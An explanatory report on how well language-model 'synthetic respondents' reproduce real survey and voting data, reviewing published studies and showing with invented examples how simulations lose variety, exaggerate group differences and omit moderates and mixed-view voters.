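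In the first test, GPT-3 took on personas based on 2,107 survey respondents and listed four words to describe each party's supporters. The researchers then showed human and generated lists to 2,873 people, who thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the generated ones were written by people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

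The second test was on votes. Its personas came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and included party and ideology. The table shows how often GPT-3 predicted the presidential candidate each respondent reported voting for.

| Respondents | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
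| Moderates | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorised the 2020 results. But strong partisans raise the overall figures a lot, because their votes are easy to predict from the party named in the persona. For independents in 2020, GPT-3 did barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.02 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Argyle and colleagues call independents the only exception and note that political scientists also find them hard to predict. The exception is important for pollsters because party is least useful for predicting how independents will vote.

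GPT-3's overall vote shares were close to the survey's in 2012, with Mitt Romney at 39.1% in the simulation and 40.4% in the survey. In 2020, Donald Trump's share was 47.2% in the simulation and 41.2% in the survey. Argyle and colleagues describe such differences as relatively small, but in a two-party vote, a six-point error in one candidate's share is a twelve-point error in the margin.

Their third test used the 2016 survey. GPT-3 received a person's real answers to all but one of a set of questions on background, attitudes and voting, and predicted the missing one. The researchers then used Cramér's V to measure how strongly each pair of answers was associated, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other. On average, V was only 0.026 lower for the simulated answers than for the human ones. But GPT-3 was given most of each person's real answers, so this close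 match may not carry over to voters simulated from only age, sex and occupation.

The result also depends on the settings. Cummins repeated this test with 66 alternative configurations, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Whose opinions a model expresses without a persona

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues examined which people a model's answers resemble by default. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the answers with those of the US public and 60 demographic groups. They could directly read the probability a model gave to each option, so they didn't need repeated runs.

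Their measure is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps people would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with N options:

score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

The overall score is the average across questions, and 1 is a perfect match. The table shows the formula applied to an invented question with four options.

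| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 |
| Model A, equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model B, one answer only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The models without further training were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. All nine models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly.

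The invented example shows why a low score doesn't prove that a model's opinions are slanted. Model B favors the most common answer and model A has no information about which answer is most common, but A scores higher because its answers are spread out. Something similar may have happened in the study, where Ada, one of the smallest models, had the highest score with every political and income group. The much larger text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, scored far lower. Santurkar and colleagues noticed this concentration and found that the model's answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates.

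Differences in one model's scores between groups are better evidence of a political lean. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people, while davinci, a model without the extra training, scored 0.77 for both.

The researchers also gave the models personas from 22 groups and asked them 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were imitating, but they still matched some groups better than others. These models are long out of date, but Jang and colleagues found the same collapse onto one answer in 2026.

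### Four levels of agreement

Suppose 100 people answer two questions, whether to raise taxes on large fortunes and whether to admit more asylum seekers. People on the left typically answer yes to both, and people on the right no to both. Ria answers yes to the tax question and no to the asylum question.

| Wealth tax, asylum | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 25 | 50 |
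| Yes, no (Ria) | 25 | 0 |
| No, yes | 25 | 0 |
| No, no | 25 | 50 |

In both the real and simulated groups, exactly half of the voters answer yes to each question. A report with one chart per question would show a perfect match, even though the simulated group has none of the mixed-view voters found in the real one. A test can detect this difference only if it compares how voters combine their answers across questions.

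| Level | Usual measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | Share of simulated answers equal to the same person's real answer | 75% at best |
| Answer distributions | Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon distance for each question | Perfect match |
| Correlations between questions | Difference in Cramér's V for each pair | 0 in reality, 1 in the simulation |
| Whole respondents | Distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one | No exact match for 50 of 100 people |

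The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no answers. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options, so it also works for questions such as which party someone supports.

Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers should be judged against a baseline, because people with the same attributes give different answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models with simple predictors, including a table of the most common answer among real people with the same attributes. On US social attitudes, the models at best matched the table. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. Larger models were no more accurate, and all the models exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

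Predicting individual votes accurately can also conflict with reproducing the correct distribution. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people like Ria vote for one party and 40 for its rival. A simulator that always names the first party is right for 60% of them. One that matches the split by naming the first party at random 60% of the time, and the rival otherwise, is right for only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A team that selects its model by individual accuracy will therefore tend to choose one that leaves out people who vote differently from most of their group.

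Comparing correlations reveals the missing voters in the two-question example, but it can fail with three questions. Suppose 200 real people are spread evenly over the eight possible combinations of yes and no. A simulation puts 50 people in each of the four combinations with either no yes or exactly two. As in the real group, half answer yes to each question, and the answers to any two questions are uncorrelated. But nobody in the simulation answers yes to just one question or to all three, so half of the real people have no match.

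Some correlation measures miss even simpler errors. Williams and colleagues calculate each demographic group's average answer to each question, then check which questions' averages rise and fall together across groups. Kumagae and Kaneko prove that shuffling the answers among the members of each group leaves this score unchanged, because the averages stay the same. The score can show whether groups differ in a realistic way, but not whether an individual's answers fit together. Checking that requires a measure calculated across individuals, such as the Cramér's V comparison Argyle and colleagues used.

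Two samples of real people will differ somewhat by chance. Ma and colleagues estimated how much by repeatedly resampling the human survey and comparing each resample with the original. A simulation can't reasonably be expected to match the survey more closely than the resamples do.

### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko's own measure, the respondent coverage gap (RCG), is based on the distance between a real person's full set of answers and the nearest simulated set. The distance is the average difference between answers to the same question. If the answers are on an ordered scale, the difference is a fraction of the scale's full range. Otherwise, it is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they are different.

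RCG = D(real → simulated) / D(real → other real)

D(real → simulated) is the distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated neighbour. D(real → other real) is the distance within which 95% of them have another real person as a neighbour. If these distances are 0.27 and 0.20, the gap is 0.27 / 0.20 = 1.35. A gap of 1 means that the simulation covers real people as well as another human sample would, and a larger gap means that it leaves more of them without a close match. The measure needs a long questionnaire because with only two questions, as in the example above, nearly everyone shares identical answers with another real person, and the formula divides by zero.

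The researchers tested six models on 100 questions from the 2024 ANES and 100 from the US part of the World Values Survey. They grouped real people who shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and generated 100 simulated respondents for each group. Each prompt included up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers. As a check, they replaced the simulated respondents with a second sample of real people, which scored 1.00 on both surveys.

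They also built comparison samples without a language model. One draws each answer independently, in proportion to the share of real respondents who gave it. Another comes from a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model that also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

| Source of respondents | RCG, 2024 ANES | RCG, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.37 | 1.27 |
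| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Independent draws | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.09 | 1.04 |

All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore every connection between a person's answers. But these baselines had a large advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same real people they were tested against, while the language models had only the attributes. In a second test, on groups with at least 200 people, the researchers fitted the baselines to one half of a sample and tested them on the other. Llama and the independent draws then tied at 1.27 on the ANES, and the baselines still did better in every other comparison.

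The second test removes the unfair overlap, but the baselines still need real answers to the same questions, so a pollster without such a survey can't use them. They are more useful for measuring how much a simulation leaves out than for replacing it.

The models' scores are high partly because their answer shares are wrong. When the researchers adjusted each model's shares to match the human ones, the ANES scores fell to between 1.18 and 1.23, which is better than independent draws but worse than the copula, a simple model of real answers. The models therefore contain some correct information about which opinions go together, though less than the copula does.

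Generating more simulated respondents improves the match only slowly. On a subset of the World Values Survey groups, independent draws reached 1.00 with 10,000 simulated people per 100 real ones. With the same number of simulated people, three open models were still between 1.09 and 1.13.

To see how the models fail, Kumagae and Kaneko reversed the measure and calculated how far each simulated person is from the nearest real one. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b scored above 1, so they produced some combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. Gemini Flash-Lite, Gemma and Llama scored below 1, so their simulated people clustered around common profiles and did not cover less typical people. The choice of the 95% threshold matters for these models, because at the median Gemini Flash-Lite and Llama covered real people better than independent draws did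 on both surveys. They may be adequate for studying typical respondents but unsuitable for estimating how many unusual ones there are.

### Larger models and more reasoning

The researchers used a smaller selection of groups to test larger models and to see how two models performed when allowed to reason for longer before answering. The scores differ slightly from those in the main test because the groups are different.

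| Model and setting | RCG, 2024 ANES | RCG, World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, no reasoning | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Independent draws | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.09 | 1.04 |

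GPT-5.4 nano improved considerably with reasoning, mostly when going from none to low effort, but gpt-oss-20b hardly changed. On the ANES, the larger models scored slightly better than independent draws. On the World Values Survey they didn't, and Gemini Pro did worse than the much cheaper Flash-Lite. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 changed no model's score by more than 0.033, so random word choice can't make up for missing variety among people.

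All six models scored lower on both surveys when the prompt included all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers instead of at most three. On the ANES, Llama's score improved from 1.27 to 1.16, about the same margin by which GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro each beat their smaller counterparts. No model scored below the copula in any setting.

More capable models also made a different kind of error. GPT-5.4 produced fewer implausible people than GPT-5.4 nano, but more of its simulated respondents resembled the same typical people. GPT-5.4 nano's simulated people were often further from real people than real people are from each other, with a reversed score of 1.19 on the ANES, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.4.

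## Checking whether simulated voters include moderates and people with mixed views

The respondent coverage gap measures how badly a simulation misses real people, but not whether the missing people are moderates, voters with mixed views or partisans with one unusual opinion. To find out, a tester has to look at where the simulated answers cluster, because a sample with too little variety can leave out moderates or consist mostly of them.

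### How the failures look in data

In this invented example, a survey asks 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans for their views on a wealth tax, from 1 (strongly in favour) to 5 (strongly against), and a researcher then simulates the same people.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Democrats | 35 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Simulated Democrats | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
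| Real Republicans | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 3.8 |
| Simulated Republicans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 4.2 |

The overall average is 3 in both samples, but the simulation has four faults. Answers vary too little within each party. They are also nearly unanimous, with 80 of 100 people in each party choosing the same option. The gap between the parties is too wide, at 2.4 points instead of 1.6. Finally, party always predicts which side a simulated person takes, because nobody is neutral or sides with the other party.

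The total variance of the answers is the sum of the variance within the parties and the variance between them. For the real voters that is 1.36 + 0.64 = 2.00, and for the simulated ones 0.16 + 1.44 = 1.60. The simulated total is only a fifth lower, so a tester who checks only the total may well pass the simulation. But party accounts for 90% of the variance among the simulated voters, compared with 32% among the real ones.

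| Failure | Moderate voters | Mixed-view voters | Middle option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little variation within a group | Disappear, or multiply if the group's average is near the middle | Get the group's usual answer on every issue | Too few or too many answers |
| Near-unanimous answers | Survive only where the middle answer is the most common one | Lose their minority opinions | Almost nobody or almost everybody |
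| Exaggerated group differences | Move towards their group's side | Lose the opinions they share with the other side | Too few answers |
| Party label decides everything | Become ordinary partisans | Become ordinary partisans | Few answers, except perhaps from independents |

A model can create false moderates when it simulates a divided group. If half of all nurses answer 1 and half answer 5, a model that gives every nurse the average answer of 3 turns them all into moderates. Reduced variance is therefore evidence that some views are missing from the simulation, but not that moderate views are missing.

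Simulations can more easily underrepresent voters with mixed views, because small errors on single questions add up. Suppose each Democrat has a 75% chance of taking the party's usual side on each issue, independently of the other issues. Across four issues, 21% of Democrats side with their party on exactly two. If a simulation raises the probability to 95%, that share falls to 1.4%.

### Pew's test of digital twins

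*Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center experiment published in September 2026, tested whether AI-generated answers can duplicate the results of high-quality polls. It used digital twins, which are simulated respondents whose personas come from detailed profiles of real individuals. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some responses look nearly universal, according to the chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*.

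Pew found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning effort, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026).

A simulation can exaggerate the differences between groups and also produce near-universal answers, but mostly on different questions. If 97% of a sample gives the same answer, two groups of equal size can differ by at most 6 points (94% and 100%). A model with both faults uses the persona too much on some questions and hardly at all on others. A tester who averages the gap between groups over all questions could miss both faults, because the gaps that are too large and those that are too small can offset each other.

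Both faults leave out simulated voters with mixed views. Exaggerated party differences remove Republicans who agree with most Democrats on one issue, and near-universal answers remove people who hold the minority opinion. Exaggerated differences also remove moderates, but whether near-universal answers do so depends on which answer has become near-universal. These are inferences from the patterns, since Pew's main comparisons concern party and demographic groups.

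The larger errors for Republicans could have several causes. A model that leans left would make simulated Republicans too liberal, while a model that relies on a stereotype would make them too conservative. Real Republicans may also disagree with one another more on the questions asked. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to know the direction of the error on each question as well as its size.

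In a 2025 study by the polling firm Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the real figures for Trump's approval and the congressional vote by between 4 and 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents it reached 15 points on disapproval of Trump. Morris and Leff explain in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (2026) that even a good overall figure resulted from many subgroup errors that partly cancelled out.

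Smaller groups had errors of up to 30 points, but some of the largest may be due to chance, because real surveys also measure small groups imprecisely. With 200 real respondents, the margin of error is about 7 points, so an error of 15 points is hard to attribute to chance. With ten respondents, the margin is about 31 points, which could account for even a 30-point error.

About 3% of the people in Verasight's survey answered "don't know", but the best model almost never gave that answer. These people differ from moderates, who have an opinion and place it in the middle. Still, a simulation that gives them firm views slightly overstates the number of partisans.

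Verasight later tried to build the strongest simulation it could. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulation reproduced the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and within subgroups. Verasight has an interest in this result because it sells access to human respondents, but researchers without a panel to sell have found similar faults.

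Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that accuracy fell substantially for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. This weakens the hope that simulation would be most useful for people pollsters struggle to reach. Black Republicans pose a problem similar to that of voters with mixed views, though they may not hold mixed views themselves, because parts of their description point to different answers. A model will give a Black Republican the views of a typical Republican if it relies on party, or those of a typical Black Democrat if it relies on race.

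### What the first ChatGPT study found, and what newer models repeat

*Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) found several of these faults in ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. The researchers gave the model personas from the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had it rate 11 social and political groups, including the parties, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

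Ma and colleagues note that all the simulated averages were within one standard deviation of the real ones. This is an easy test to pass, because if real ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simulated average can be 24 points too low and still pass.

The simulated voters' ratings varied less than those of real people. For party ratings, this would most underrepresent people with lukewarm or mixed feelings. A moderate Republican might give her own party 60 and the Democrats 45. If nearly all simulated Republicans give the Democrats about 20, the simulation includes almost no one like her, even if 20 is close to the real average. This effect on moderates is again an inference, because ratings clustered around 45 would overrepresent them instead.

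Bisbee and colleagues also checked whether simulated data led to the same conclusions as human data about how respondents' traits, such as age or education, affected their ratings. According to *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, 48% of the relationships estimated from simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones. Nearly a third of those, or roughly one in seven of all the relationships, pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign that used such data to find persuadable voters could easily target the wrong people.

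Newer models' answers still lack variety in most tests. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of individuals from detailed data about them and ran 19 preregistered studies, with the analysis fixed in advance. The twins' answers varied less than people's, and the correlation between a twin's answers and those of its human counterpart was only about 0.2. More data about each person made the differences between twins somewhat more realistic, but the twins still did not reproduce the person's exact answers.

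Results also remain sensitive to the prompt. ChatGPT's ratings changed when Bisbee and colleagues adjusted the wording, and again when they repeated the exercise after an update. Kennedy and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts in each persona, while keeping the facts and their wording the same, could move overall results by ten points or more. Moderates may therefore be missing under one prompt and present under another, so testing a single prompt can't establish whether a model simulates them.

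Outside politics, too, models can get the relationship between groups and opinions wrong. Ma and colleagues' simulated music listeners differed too much by sex and race, and some of the links between class and taste were out of date. The simulated listeners also liked too many kinds of music. A model can therefore make one error that affects everyone it simulates and also exaggerate the differences between groups.

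### Personas that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation for why simulated groups can look realistic even when the individuals in them don't. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 attributes, including age, education, income and 21 personal values such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions as these personas about politics, immigration, climate, trust and other subjects. The researchers asked each question in a new conversation and compared the answers with those of the real person behind the persona.

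They used a statistical model to predict the answers from the 31 attributes. The table shows how much variance the attributes explained, averaged over the 15 questions and scaled so that the total variance of the human answers is 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

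Real people's profiles leave most of the variance in their answers unexplained. This unexplained variance includes everything that makes two people with the same profile disagree, along with careless answers and other measurement error. Simulated answers contain less than a third as much of it. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, because the persona determines a simulated answer far more strongly than the same facts determine a real one.

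Total variance is a worse guide, because simulated people can disagree more than real people do while still giving answers that are predictable from their personas. Gemini's answers varied more than the human ones on six of the 15 questions, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. On whether children should above all learn obedience, differences between personas alone produced 1.22 times the entire human variance in both models.

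Measurement error can't explain the whole difference. If half of the human variance were error, the attributes would explain about 38% of the remaining variance, compared with 73% of the variance for GPT-5-mini and 70% for Gemini.

The models' answers had a correlation of 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the matched person. By the study's estimate, even a perfect guess at the average answer for each profile would reach only about 0.44, because the persona doesn't contain the remaining differences between people. A researcher who wants to reproduce them has to add them from another source, since asking the model again doesn't supply them. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unexplained variation among people.

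Longer descriptions may not solve the problem either. The survey company Prolific compared 996 Americans with simulations that used no description, a demographic description, or a demographic description and an interview transcript. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that the researchers recommend such simulations for exploratory work, not as a substitute for measurement. Prolific has a financial interest in this conclusion because its business is recruiting human participants.

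### One cue for several issues

The European study also shows how mixed views could get lost. Both models' answers depended heavily on whichever personal value was closest in meaning to the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance a persona attached to equal treatment accounted for 67% of what the attributes could predict about GPT-5-mini's answers. For real people, it accounted for 14%, less than their country did.

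The same value was also the strongest single influence on GPT-5-mini's answers about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, at 19%. If Ria's persona says that equal treatment matters a great deal to her, the model will tend to say correctly that she supports redistribution and incorrectly that she supports more immigration. This example is a guess about one person, but it fits the overall pattern, because using the same cue to answer questions on two issues makes the answers correlated.

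Suchecki and Florès measured how tightly the issues were tied with the participation ratio, which estimates the number of separate patterns in the answers. With 15 questions it is 15 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if a single pattern determines them all. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The ratio can be written as:

participation ratio = 15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation between two questions)

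Working backwards gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. If the answers follow a bell curve and a positive correlation means that left-wing views go together, about 44% of real people would be left of the middle on one such question and right of it on the other, compared with 38% of Gemini's simulated people. This moderate loss of mixed views grows with the number of issues, and it will be larger for pairs of questions that share a strong cue.

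The design may exaggerate the role of values. The researchers always put the list of 21 values last in the persona, directly before the question. They also told the models to play a "consumer", an odd role for questions about immigration. Both choices could affect which cue most influences the answers, though they are less likely to explain why the models left so little variation unexplained.

The study has no direct result for moderates because its personas didn't specify a party or ideology. Its closest evidence is about political interest. Among real people, 55% said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5% of Gemini's simulated people and 8% of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of personas. A pollster studying voters who ignore politics would find very few of them in such a sample. If these voters give more middle answers than others,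 the sample would also have too few middle answers.

Across all 15 questions, the most popular option received about 46% of the models' answers and 30% of people's. On the question about worry over climate change, 44% of people chose the most popular answer, while Gemini chose it 55% of the time. Whether this concentration underrepresents moderates depends on which option gains share, so a tester should report the middle option's share separately for every question that has one.

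### Machine bias or stereotypes

Most explanations of these errors assume that a model favours some people's opinions, such as those of liberals, or stereotypes each group. In 2025, Boelaert and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call machine bias. As Suchecki and Florès summarise it, a model's answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, but the direction of the bias changes unpredictably from one topic to the next. The errors would therefore not consistently favour any group or ideology.

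The accounts predict different errors when a tester compares two groups on at least two questions. In this invented example, a minus sign means the simulated answers are too far left, and a plus sign means they are too far right.

| Account | Democrats, wealth tax | Republicans, wealth tax | Democrats, asylum | Republicans, asylum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model leans left | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
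| The model stereotypes parties | −10 | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Machine bias | −10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |

If the model leans left, its errors have the same sign for every party and question. If it stereotypes, the sign depends on the party, and under machine bias it depends on the question. Real errors will mix all three, but a tester can separate them with simple averages. The average of all the errors estimates the lean, and half the difference between the parties' average errors estimates the stereotyping. The error that both parties share on a question, after subtracting the lean, is the machine bias for that question.

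Two questions are too few for a test, because any two errors with opposite signs would look like machine bias. A convincing test would need dozens of questions on different subjects, with several wordings of each. The tester should also hold some questions back and try to predict the direction of the errors on them, which she can do if a lean or a stereotype causes the errors but not if machine bias does.

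The European results are evidence against the purest form of machine bias. Eight of the 15 questions, covering redistribution, climate, immigration, authority and religion, have a fairly clear liberal answer. GPT-5-mini's average was more liberal than the human average on all eight, and Gemini's on seven. If the direction on each of the five topics were a coin toss, a model would lean liberal on all five about once in 32 tries. This is decent evidence of a common direction, but the size of the shift varies widely. GPT-5-mini's was 0.73 standard deviations on whether immigrants improve the country and only 0.09 on loyalty to leaders. A general lean doesn't explain that difference, so some of the error still depends on the question.

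The two models also shifted in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, so a team can't assume that averaging them will cancel out their biases. It would on a few questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, where Gemini's answers were too suspicious and GPT-5-mini's too trusting.

Pew's findings have more than one possible explanation. Machine bias would produce near-universal answers on a question where the bias is strong, while exaggerated differences between groups point to stereotyping. Larger errors for Republicans could come from a left lean, a stereotype or both.

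Stereotyping removes mixed-view voters because it pushes each person's answers toward her group's side, while machine bias can create false ones. If machine bias makes everybody too left-wing on taxes and too right-wing on asylum, the simulated electorate fills up with people with views like Ria's. The number of mixed-view voters could be correct by accident while their opinions are wrong, so a tester should check which views they combine as well as how many there are.

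### Party labels and voters without a party

Adding a person's party and ideology usually improves a simulation of votes. In a case study on the 2024 US election that Suchecki and Florès cite, such attitudes had the strongest and most consistent effect of anything the researchers added to the persona. But these details can override the rest of the description.

In early tests, GPT-3 predicted moderates' votes much less well than strong partisans', and in 2020 it did barely better than chance for independents. These results are direct measurements for moderates and independents, unlike the inferences from reduced variance. However, a moderate's vote may be easy to predict from a party label alone, and predicting it correctly doesn't mean that the simulated person holds moderate views.

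A voter without a party label is harder to simulate in a country with several parties. Random guessing is right half the time with two candidates, but only one time in six with six parties. A moderate voter may also hesitate between two or three parties with similar positions, and the persona may not include her reasons for choosing one.

In *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz tested whether GPT-3.5 could predict how individuals voted in the 2017 German election. They gave it personas that matched participants in the German Longitudinal Election Study. The model relied heavily on party identification and overestimated the vote for the Greens and Die Linke. It predicted the votes of typical groups, such as partisans, better than those of people who had more complicated reasons for their choice.

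The surplus for two parties on the left must have come from other parties' voters, but the totals don't show whether those were Social Democrats, Christian Democrats or liberals. A table comparing real votes with simulated ones would show this, and whether the surplus came mainly from people without a party. If it did, the model probably gives a default answer when the strongest cue, party affiliation, is missing. If partisans are affected as much, the missing party label isn't the main problem.

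GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and newer ones may be biased towards different parties. In the 2025 German audit, Gemini recommended Die Linke to fewer voters than the matching formula did, while GPT-3.5 had simulated too many votes for the party. These results don't contradict each other, because the models, elections and tasks were all different, but a team can't assume that a simulation has the same party biases as a voting adviser.

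Leaving out the party label may replace one stereotype with another, because the model may rely on the next cue. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for a question, the persona explained about half as much of the variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, and the model relied on a few of the remaining attributes. In a political persona, the next cue could be religion, race or living in a big city.

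A better test is to run every persona three times, once with the person's party, once with no mention of party, and once with a statement that the person supports no party. If the policy answers change a lot between the first two runs, they depend heavily on the party label. The third run shows how the model simulates independents. Some independents are moderates, others have mixed views, and others hardly follow politics. If the model gives all of them the middle answer, it is wrongly treating everyone without a party as a moderate.

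### Counting moderates and mixed-view voters

A tester can distinguish moderates from voters with mixed views by calculating two numbers for each person. Each answer is scored from -2 (firmly left) to +2 (firmly right). Direction is the absolute value of the person's average score, and strength is the average of the absolute values of their scores.

| Voter | Answers | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
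| Moderate | 0, -1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ria | -2, 2, -2, 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Left-wing voter | -2, -2, -1, -2 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

A moderate has a low strength, a mixed-view voter has a high strength but a low direction, and a consistent partisan is high on both. The tester should fix the limits before seeing the simulated answers, for example a strength of at most 0.75 for moderates, and a strength of at least 1 with a direction of at most 0.5 for mixed-view voters. She then compares the shares of moderates and mixed-view voters with those in the real survey, for each party and for people without a party. If 20% of 1,000 real respondents have mixed views, the margin of error is about 2.5 points, so a simulated share of 5% is a cause for concern, while 18% is within the margin.

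These measures need questions on several issues. The agree-or-disagree statements should include about as many left-wing as right-wing ones, because otherwise a person who agrees with everything looks like a partisan. "Don't know" has to stay separate from the middle option, as in a voting advice application. The tester should also compare answers on each issue, since two groups can have the same share of mixed-view voters even when the voters in one group combine quite different opinions from those in the other.

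Defenders of simulation can object that some of the missing mixed-view voters are only a product of survey error. If a respondent clicks carelessly and gives some left-wing answers and some right-wing ones, the survey counts her as a mixed-view voter, so a model that omits her removes an error. The objection is serious because the unexplained variation in human answers does include such noise.

Surveys that interview the same people twice can help distinguish real mixed views from careless answers. If a respondent wants a wealth tax and stricter asylum limits in both March and September, she probably holds both views. The tester can count only the people who stay in the same category both times and check how many of them closely match a simulated voter. If the survey repeats only a few questions, some careless respondents will still give consistent answers by chance, so the tester should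 estimate their number from how often people change their answers.

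## Using simulated voters for forecasts and correcting them with real surveys

Elections are a good test of simulated voters because researchers can compare the simulation with the official vote count. For most survey questions, they can only compare it with a real survey, which has errors of its own.

### Why a forecast must come before the vote

A model exposed to coverage of an election can repeat the result without simulating anyone, so tests on past elections can't separate skill from memory. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* makes this point about most earlier studies. Published polls can help a model in the same way. In previous experiments, one of Verasight's simulations came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and 1.8 points on the congressional vote, two questions that US pollsters ask constantly. On newer or less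 prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points.

Party labels in the personas can also make a simulation look better than it is. Suppose that 46% of voters are Democrats, 44% are Republicans and 10% are independents, and that all partisans vote for their own party. A model that copies the labels and picks a party for each independent at random predicts 95% of votes correctly. It forecasts a Democratic lead of 2 points, as it would in any year with the same mix of labels. But the model has no information about how independents, the only voters whose choice is in doubt, will vote. If they vote 70 to 30 for the Democrats, the true lead is 6 points.

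To test a forecast fairly, the researcher fixes the personas, prompt and model version before the vote and deposits the forecast where she can't change it. She should also score a simple rule, such as copying the party labels, on the same personas. If the model doesn't beat that rule, its accuracy came from the labels.

### Two forecasts of the 2026 midterms

Researchers at Verasight, which sells human surveys, froze a forecast for 14 competitive Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 election, so they couldn't adjust it once the results were in.

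For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million voter types. They had set the size of each type to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. They compared the forecasts with polling averages from the same day and measured both against the early returns of 5 November, which they used in place of final results.

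| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error toward the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

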